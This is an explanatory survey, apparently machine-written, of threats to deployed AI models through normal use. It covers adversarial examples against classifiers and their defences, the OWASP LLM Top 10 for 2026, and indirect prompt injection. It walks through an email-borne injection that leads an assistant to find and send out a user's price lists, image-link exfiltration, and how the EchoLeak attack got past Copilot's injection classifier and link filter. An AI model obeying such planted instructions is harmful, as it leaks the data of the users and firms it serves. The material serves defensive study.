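# Threats through normal use of a deployed AI model: malicious inputs, output misuse and data leakage

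## What a deployed model takes in and gives out, and who can exploit it

A deployed AI model is one that a company has put into service, so that people or other programs can send it inputs and get outputs back. The input may be a photograph, a bank transaction or a question in English, and the output may be a label, a score, a paragraph of text or an order to another program. A threat through use is a way to cause harm just by giving a deployed model inputs or using its outputs. The attacker uses the model much as any customer would, whereas some other attacks require breaking in to reach the servers, the training data or the files that hold the model. People who mean no harm can also cause damage through normal use, for instance when they paste a client's medical file into a chat window or act on a false answer.

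### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, "Can I still claim my train ticket from March? If so, please file it." The assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Her company is the operator, meaning it built the product on the model and chose its settings and tools. It also wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before anything the user types. In it, the company might describe two tools, one for looking up expenses and one for filing claims, and instruct the model to follow the company's own rules. The employee never sees the system prompt.

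Her question comes next. The developer did not train the model on this firm's expense rules, so the application has to fetch them. The *AI Security Overview* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, divides this work into five stages. Before anyone asks a question, software collects the firm's files, wiki pages, tickets and emails (ingestion). It cuts them into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning (indexing). When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's (retrieval) and copies them into the model's input (augmentation). The model then writes its output (generation).

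Everything the model reads before it answers makes up its context window. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number, so the model receives a single sequence of numbers. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

The model may first output a tool call instead of an answer. The call is a line in a fixed format that names the expense lookup and the month of March. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so the application runs it and adds the result to the context window, for example "train, 14 March, 86 euros, not yet claimed". The model then continues, perhaps with a second call that files the claim, and finally writes a sentence for the employee. A language model that can call tools over several steps in this way is an agent.

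The system prompt, the question, the expense rules and the lookup result all reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train their models to give the system prompt more weight, but this training only makes a model tend to favour the system prompt and does not guarantee it. OWASP warns that retrieved documents, tool output and stored memory may steer a model even when engineers meant them only as data. Database engineers addressed a similar problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the data can never run as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, in comments published by ReversingLabs, says that the context window has no equivalent.

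A classifier gives an attacker much less to work with. For example, a classifier in a car takes an image from the camera and returns a label and a confidence score, such as "stop sign, 0.97". It has no system prompt and no place for an instruction, so an attacker can't manipulate it by telling it what to do. An attacker can still alter the input so that the model returns the wrong label, which is called evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites stop signs that were misclassified as speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. In another attack, called membership inference, someone submits a person's record to a model and studies the details of the output, such as the confidence score, which can sometimes reveal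 whether that record was in the training data.

### Where the boundary runs

OWASP groups threats to AI systems by whether the attack comes during development, through use of the running model, or by another route against the running system. It calls attacks through use "input threats". Threats through use include all of these attacks, as well as ordinary users' accidents.

An attacker who slips false examples into the training data changes the model before anyone uses it, so this is not a threat through normal use, even though the damage only appears in use. The same is true if the attacker later sends a special input to trigger the corrupted behaviour, because that input would do nothing without the earlier tampering. By contrast, planting a false page in the company wiki is a threat through normal use, because the model reads the page while it answers and its parameters, the numbers learned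 in training, don't change.

Breaking into a server and copying the model file is ordinary data theft, which is also out of scope. Model extraction is in scope because it requires only the access a customer gets. For example, a rival might send the model a hundred thousand questions, keep the answers and train their own model on them. Some attacks combine steps that are in scope with steps that are not. OWASP describes an adversary who steals a model, experiments on it, and then presents a crafted input to the deployed system. That input is in scope even though the theft is not, and the operator who receives it cannot see where the attacker practised.

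### Who does it, and who pays

A malicious user types the attack and sees the reply immediately. The user may be attempting a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce output its developer or operator set it up to refuse. The people harmed may never have heard of the service.

A third party may attack without an account by planting content where a model will read it while serving someone else, such as in a web page, a CV or an email with a line of white text on a white background. Instructions that reach a model this way are called an indirect prompt injection. In the expense example, a supplier could send an invoice containing an instruction to forward the last ten claims to an outside address. The employee whose question brings up that invoice has done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack.

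Ordinary users can cause harm without being attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, sensitive information typically leaks when users accidentally enter it into a model and the system later exposes it to others. Users also act on wrong answers they could have checked.

| Actor | Route | What is harmed | Who bears the loss |
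|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Gets forbidden help through a jailbreak | Safety or property of outsiders | Victims of the fraud or attack; the operator's reputation |
| Malicious user | Alters an image or file so that a classifier mislabels it | A decision that rests on the label | Whoever relies on the classifier |
| Malicious user | Draws training data out of the model's answers | Privacy | People whose data the developer used |
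| Malicious user | Sends masses of queries | The model's commercial value, or the computing budget | Developer or operator |
| Third party | Hides instructions in content that a model will read | Private data, accounts, files | The user whom the model was serving, and their employer |
| Ordinary user | Pastes in confidential material | Confidentiality | Employer, clients, patients |
| Ordinary user | Acts on a wrong answer | A decision | The user, or the people for whom they decide |

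In most of these rows, the person harmed is not the one who could have prevented the harm. For example, an operator saves staff time by letting an assistant send email, but if a hidden instruction causes the assistant to email a client's records to an attacker, the client may bear the loss.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model, with its parameters on their own machine. They can calculate which small change to the input would push the output furthest in the direction they want, make that change, and repeat the process. They don't need to steal the parameters of an open-weight model, because the developer has published them.

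An attacker with only query access, also called black-box access, can send inputs and see the outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can learn from small changes in them. For example, a drop from 0.97 to 0.91 shows that the last change to the input helped. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the label changes. Queries also cost money and can leave traces in the operator's logs.

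Many attackers can avoid most of that by preparing the attack on a similar model. They download an open model that does the same job, or train one on answers they have collected, and develop the attack with full knowledge of that model. They then send only the finished input to the real target. This often works because models that learned the same task from similar data tend to share their mistakes. OWASP notes that such attackers can prepare efficiently and without anyone noticing. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives only limited protection, and model extraction is a security risk as well as a commercial loss because attackers can use the copy to develop further attacks.

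A third party who plants content is at a disadvantage because they usually can't see the model's reply. They can make up for much of this by opening an account with the same product and testing the attack there. Attackers also benefit from knowing the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Testing a defence only against attackers who know nothing about it is a weak test.

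### Three ways to classify the threats

OWASP's AI Exchange guide groups input threats mainly by what the attacker does to the model: evasion, prompt injection, data extraction, model extraction, and resource exhaustion. Vassilev and colleagues sort threats by what the attacker wants, which may be to make the system unavailable, damage the integrity of its outputs, compromise privacy, or misuse the model for something its makers meant to prevent. One technique can then appear under several objectives. Their index for generative AI lists prompt injection under all four and indirect prompt injection under all except misuse, which makes sense because users misuse a model on their own behalf.

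The third classification is a ranking. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, where LLM stands for large language model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on the document, gives the order as follows:

1. Prompt Injection
2. Sensitive Information Disclosure
3. Excessive Agency, which means more powers for the model than its task requires
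4. Supply Chain
5. Data and Model Poisoning
6. Unbounded Consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden Context Exposure
9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses
10. Improper Output Handling

The fourth and fifth entries are mostly not threats through use. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act as agents.

The classifications differ most clearly over harm without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures such as inaccuracy when no adversary is involved, while the Top 10 includes them under Misinformation, one of its leading risks.

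| Case | OWASP's AI Exchange | Vassilev and colleagues | Top 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered image fools a classifier | Evasion | Integrity | Not covered |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Prompt injection | Misuse | Prompt Injection |
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant send out private mail | Prompt injection | Privacy | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency |
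| A rival copies a model through queries | Extraction of the model | Privacy (in the index for predictive AI) | Unbounded Consumption |
| A user acts on a false answer | Not an input threat | Out of scope | Misinformation |

### Votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the Top 10 relied only on practitioners' votes. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that for 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents and built classifiers to analyze them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The vote made up 75% of the ranking and the incidents 25%. The project leads kept the data's weight low because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

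The vote and the incident data differed sharply on two entries. Voters ranked Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and explains, in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

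That may well be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the count. The number of recorded successes would be just as low if few people attacked, or if attacks succeeded and nobody recorded them. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, so an injection that works against one company's set-up may never be listed, and the victim may not notice it.

The way incidents are classified can also hide injections. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, describes how the OWASP document arranges its ten risks in rings, with injection as an entry point, excessive agency as an amplifier, and data disclosure as an impact. One attack can involve all three, but it will be counted as disclosure if the person reporting it knows only what was lost. About 14% of the collected records also had too little detail to classify, and some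 of those could be injections.

Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, the numbers are probably low because of the controls around the models, or one of the more mundane explanations above, rather than the models' own resistance. One way to find out would be to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones that attackers target equally often. If OWASP's account is correct, the poorly defended ones should show many successful injections.

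### Small chances and many tries

Unlike incident records, experiments include a count of failed attempts. The usual measure is an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal. The choice between the two matters because a test case may allow many attempts.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

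1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It reaches 50% after 139 attempts and 95% after 598. A defence that cuts p tenfold, to 0.05%, lowers the chance over 200 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts is back at about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a tester has 200 attack texts, of which one always works against a certain model and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is again 0.5%, so the formula still gives a 63% chance of success over 200 attempts. But an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance, while one who sends each text once is certain to succeed.

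Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p over time, while operators can cut n by limiting request rates or closing accounts that show unusual activity. If 200 assistants read a web page containing planted content, that amounts to 200 attempts, though the attacker only has to plant it once. But if those assistants all run the same model with similar system prompts, the attack will tend to succeed or fail on all of them together, so a success is likely to mean many victims.

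## Altered inputs that make a classifier decide wrongly

Vassilev and colleagues list evasion attacks on linear spam filters from 2004, before neural networks made evasion well known. In 2013 two groups independently found a way to compute such attacks against neural networks. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the usual demonstration, a person still recognizes the object in the altered photograph, but the classifier returns a different label, often with high confidence.

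### The smallest change that flips the label

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and δ for the change. The attacker wants to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An attacker who needs one particular label t, say another person's name from a face recognition system, replaces the condition with f(x + δ) = t. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. None of these matches human perception very well. For example, nobody would notice if a detailed photograph were shifted one pixel to the left, but the shift changes nearly every value in it.

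Researchers often instead fix a limit ε on the size of the change to an input and look for the change within that limit that most increases the loss. The loss measures how wrong an output is, and training works by reducing it.

A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can be enough to change the decision. Suppose a filter multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and blocks anything with a total above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker's message scores 0.3. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05. They lower every feature with a positive weight by that amount and raise every feature with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 off the score. All 1,000 together take off 0.5, so the score falls to −0.2 and the message gets through.

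*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalises this. If an input has n features, the average weight size is m, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the score can shift by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can change.

Random changes have far less effect. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 features up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the moves would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.016, roughly thirty times smaller than the worst case. This is why a classifier can classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on an image altered by a much fainter pattern computed to mislead it.

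### One step, then many

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves linearly enough near any given input for the same trick to work. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Their fast gradient sign method keeps only the signs of those slopes and moves every pixel by the full budget:

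δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The calculation takes about as much work as one training step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The budget there was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, though the digits stay readable. On a network for ordinary photographs, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label in their demonstration.

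One large step can overshoot, because the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

δₜ = clip(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y))).

The attacker starts from a random change within a set limit. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any change that exceeds the limit. A common setting lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels and takes ten steps of 2 levels each. Clipping is needed because ten such steps could move a pixel by 20 levels.

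Linearity may not be the whole explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns which predict the label in the training data but which people don't use. On that account, the attacker is changing real evidence that a person wouldn't look at.

### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker with only query access can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it from changes in the model's confidence scores. Estimating a single gradient for that colour photograph by nudging one input value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries, so practical methods nudge many values at once in random directions and combine the results.

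If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and blend it towards the original in small random steps. They keep a step only if the label stays wrong. After enough steps, the input looks like the original but lies just across the model's decision boundary.

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an altered input that works, whereas OWASP's *Input threats* guide puts the typical number in the thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. The difference matters to an operator who hopes to stop the search by limiting queries, but neither figure applies to an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model.

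Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between two networks, one trained normally and one trained to resist attacks. Adversarial examples computed on the resistant network fooled the normal one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples computed on the normal network itself. According to Vassilev and colleagues, how well an attack transfers depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's substitute model is. They also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that carry over between network designs, so an attacker can compute one once and reuse it.

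### Stickers and spectacles

Altering an image with a faint pattern over its whole area requires control of the exact pixel values. An attacker who wants to fool a camera does not have that control, and distance, angle, light and the lens would obscure a change of a few brightness levels.

A physical attack usually changes a small area instead, by any amount. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass for someone else, and have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. To make the pattern work in real conditions, the attacker chooses one that raises the average loss over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, rather than the loss on one picture. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the pattern has to work in all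 the relevant ones. A pattern on a road sign also has to work at a series of distances, because the car is moving.

People can see a patch, so the attacker relies on them mistaking it for graffiti or a fashion choice. A defence against changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel gives no assurance against patches, because a patch can turn a black pixel white.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. As a formula, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

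min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, usually solved roughly with projected gradient descent, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result.

In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which is consistent with random changes largely cancelling out. When the adversarially trained model failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. These tests used the one-step attack, so they overstate how well the defence works.

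RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. It records a lower result for a model when someone finds an attack that works better. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Models are ranked by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

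| Model | Test images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the ranking, April 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of the ranking | CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it in first place. An attacker can make it mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

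More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to many smaller training runs and used them to decide how to split computing power between a larger model and more training data. They then trained the leading model on 300 million synthetic images. Attacking each image in ten steps makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation. The fitted curves also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing power is used. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would run for about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

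They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their model and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. Some of the attacks changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, the leading model should be compared with a ceiling of about 90% rather than 100%.

The table may also understate how much accuracy the defence loses, because its normally trained model is only about one point more accurate than the leading robust one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with better baselines. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.50% accurate, and the leading robust model makes about twelve or thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel matched robust models to ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture,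 the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because every match there was direct, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 matches used a related architecture. A loss of 8.5 points means about one extra mistake in every twelve images, even when nobody is attacking the model.

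### A guarantee from added noise

Adversarial training only shows that the attacks someone tried didn't work. Randomised smoothing gives a proof, for a limited kind of change. To classify an image, the operator makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 length below

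R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter that result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound for every other label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

If σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and at least 90% of noisy copies are classified as "stop sign" and at most 10% as anything else, then the radius is R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could reach that radius by changing 1,000 pixel values by about 5 brightness levels each. If the "stop sign" share rises to 99%, the radius grows to 1.16.

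The proof works because shifting the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of length 0.5 in this example leaves the winning label with at least 61% of the copies, and its share doesn't fall to half until the shift reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

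On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0 the certified share was 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44% because the larger radius needs stronger noise. Both radii are also smaller than the ℓ2 length of about 6 that results from changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4 levels each, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

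The operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the number of samples limits the radius. If the operator runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies to certify one answer and all of them get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% sure that the label's true probability is above about 99.3%, which caps the radius at 1.23 for σ = 0.5.

Later work has tried to improve both accuracy and speed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) removes the noise with an image-generating model before classification, and raises certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by treating the network as linear around each input. The original proof did not need this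 assumption, so the strength of the new method's guarantee depends on how it accounts for the approximation error.

Formal verification checks mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter its label, rather than testing a sample of changes. It has mostly worked on small networks. One verified model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

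### Why detectors and clever defences keep failing

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. OWASP describes a control of this kind, which flags inputs that differ significantly from the training data. But an adversarial example can be extremely close to a normal image, and the attacker can look for a change that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's alarm score low. For an attacker who knows both networks, this is much the same calculation as fooling the classifier alone. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and that later work found detecting adversarial examples to be as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

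Detectors also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a payment service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest inputs produces about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

Other kinds of defence have failed because of how their developers tested them. Many made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classification, a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value. The measured gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent gets stuck and the model appears robust. An attacker can get around this by applying the rounding when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe how this substitution broke several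 defences, and how another team got past 13 more by designing a separate attack for each.

RobustBench records smaller cases of the same thing. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside an adversarially trained model, seemed to improve all three of the models below under the standard attacks. Adaptive attacks, which replaced MeanSparse's operator with a smooth approximation when computing slopes, reversed the result for all three.

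| Model that received the add-on | Robust accuracy without it | With it, standard attacks | With it, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Bunzel's comparison uses the standard attacks, so it still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. A defence from 2021 fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when testers added examples computed on the older model from which its developers had built it. Examples transferred from another model should normally do worse than a direct attack, so when they do better, the direct attack was probably not working properly. Two other defences, presented at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, are in the ranking with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%.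 Every accuracy in the ranking, including the leader's, is an upper limit that a better attack can only lower.

### Deployed systems and what attackers do to them

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand small pixel changes, but many commercial classifiers take other kinds of input. A malware author can't slightly change every byte of a program, because the program still has to run. Someone trying to fool a fraud detector can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't easily make an account ten years old. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs in such settings, and that researchers have had to build the constraints into the search for altered inputs. Using this approach, researchers have produced working Android malware that evades detection.

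Researchers have also got past commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues describe, among other examples, a universal attack on security company Cylance's AI malware detector and an attack on a neural network that detects malware's traffic to its controllers. In another example, researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. All of these were demonstrations rather than criminal attacks.

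Findings conflict for models that take both pictures and text. Some studies found that combining the two makes a model harder to fool, while others fooled such models by altering the picture and the text together. A picture can also carry written instructions for an agent, which is a form of prompt injection and needs no computed pattern. Adversarial training is a doubtful remedy because, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, these models are already expensive to train without adding attacks.

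There is good evidence that this mathematics has little to do with crime. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. A research team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many aimed at unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, in a scheme worth $2.5 million.

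These cases show that simple tricks are common and sometimes work. They are weaker evidence that attackers never use optimisation. The 100 phishing pages came from those the detector had marked as uncertain, but an optimised attack tends to produce a confident mistake, and a page misclassified with confidence would not have been in that group. ID.me's count of 80,000 attempts likewise includes only those it noticed.

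Operators should therefore test against crops, blurs, masks and wigs first, since high robust accuracy against changes of 8 brightness levels doesn't show that a classifier can withstand any of them. Computed attacks become more worthwhile when simple tricks have stopped working and the attacker can reuse one successful input many times. Email filters and malware detectors fit this description better than identity checks do, because an attacker can send the same altered file to a million addresses, while a wig works for one applicant at a time.

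## Instructions hidden in content that a model reads

An attacker can often misuse a language model by writing instructions in ordinary English, putting them in a document and waiting for somebody's assistant to read it, whereas fooling a classifier takes an altered picture or file. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for attacks on applications that mix trusted and untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct injection, which a user types, and indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, an email or a file.

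### One sequence of tokens

Comparing hidden instructions with SQL injection is useful mostly for showing how the two differ. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and the program behind it pastes the answer into a database command. If an attacker types a surname followed by a command of their own, the database runs both. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately.

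A language model does not separate instructions from data, because a stranger's email reaches it in the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt. This point is central to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Markers and training can make a model favour the operator's text, but he points out that the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. A filter for known attack phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

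Perfect labels would not solve the problem either, because people want assistants to act on what they read. If a colleague emails the user asking to move a meeting to Thursday, a good assistant offers to move it, even though the request didn't come from the user. Whether an instruction in a document is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, and the wording alone may not reveal either.

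David C prefers a comparison with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. An outsider can't search a company's mailbox, but the company's assistant can, and it also reads the outsider's email. In ordinary software, engineers can fix this by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't do that reliably when all the requests reach it as one text, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

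For an operator, this means judging the risk by the tools the model can call. In the worst case, an injection lets the attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to all of those tools. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the operator can't accept the risk that remains after adding controls.

David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after programmers had built databases into many websites without protection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Safer defaults eventually made SQL injection rare, but he thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have an equally effective fix. His argument shows that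 nothing in the design of current models guarantees that they keep instructions separate from data. Experiments are needed to measure how often a particular model follows a planted instruction.

### From an email to a theft

Suppose a sales manager has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, read messages and send them. An attacker sends her an ordinary-looking email about a trade fair, with one passage meant for whatever software handles her mail. The attack can work even if she never opens the email.

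On Monday she asks the assistant which messages need a reply. It fetches the recent ones, and the attacker's passage enters the context window along with her request.

If the model follows the passage, it outputs a tool call that searches her mailbox for price lists. The application runs the search because she is allowed to see her own price lists, and it adds the results to the context window.

A second tool call emails them to an address the attacker chose. The assistant then writes the summary she asked for, which may contain no sign of the earlier steps.

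The last step can also work without an email tool. A web address can carry data in its final part, and the server that receives a request for that address can record the data. If the assistant's reply contains an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes the price lists, the manager's browser requests the image to display it, and the lists can reach the attacker before she has read the reply.

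Three things together make this theft possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops the theft, but other harms remain possible.

| Condition removed | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant has nothing secret to send | A planted instruction makes it send fraudulent messages in the user's name |
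| Untrusted content | The attacker's text never reaches the model | The assistant sends a file to the wrong person by mistake |
| Outward communication | The data stays inside the company | A planted instruction makes it delete files or leave an urgent message out of a summary |

In practice the three conditions are hard to keep apart. A mailbox supplies private data, untrusted content and usually a way to send data out. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that met all three conditions. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private projects and publish changes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, so they can accidentally combine three tools that are harmless separately but may be dangerous together.

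Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitLab's chatbot, where he saw this kind of attack between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data left. The model could still follow a planted instruction after such a fix.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft has repeatedly blocked routes by which data could leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but anyone can email its users. Researchers at the company Aim Security used this in an attack called EchoLeak, which they made public in June 2025.

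*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past several controls. They wrote a long email covering many everyday office subjects, so that some passage would be close to whatever the employee asked and Copilot would be more likely to retrieve the email. Microsoft's classifier for catching injections missed the email, which was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside addresses from its answers, but not when they were written in one particular way.

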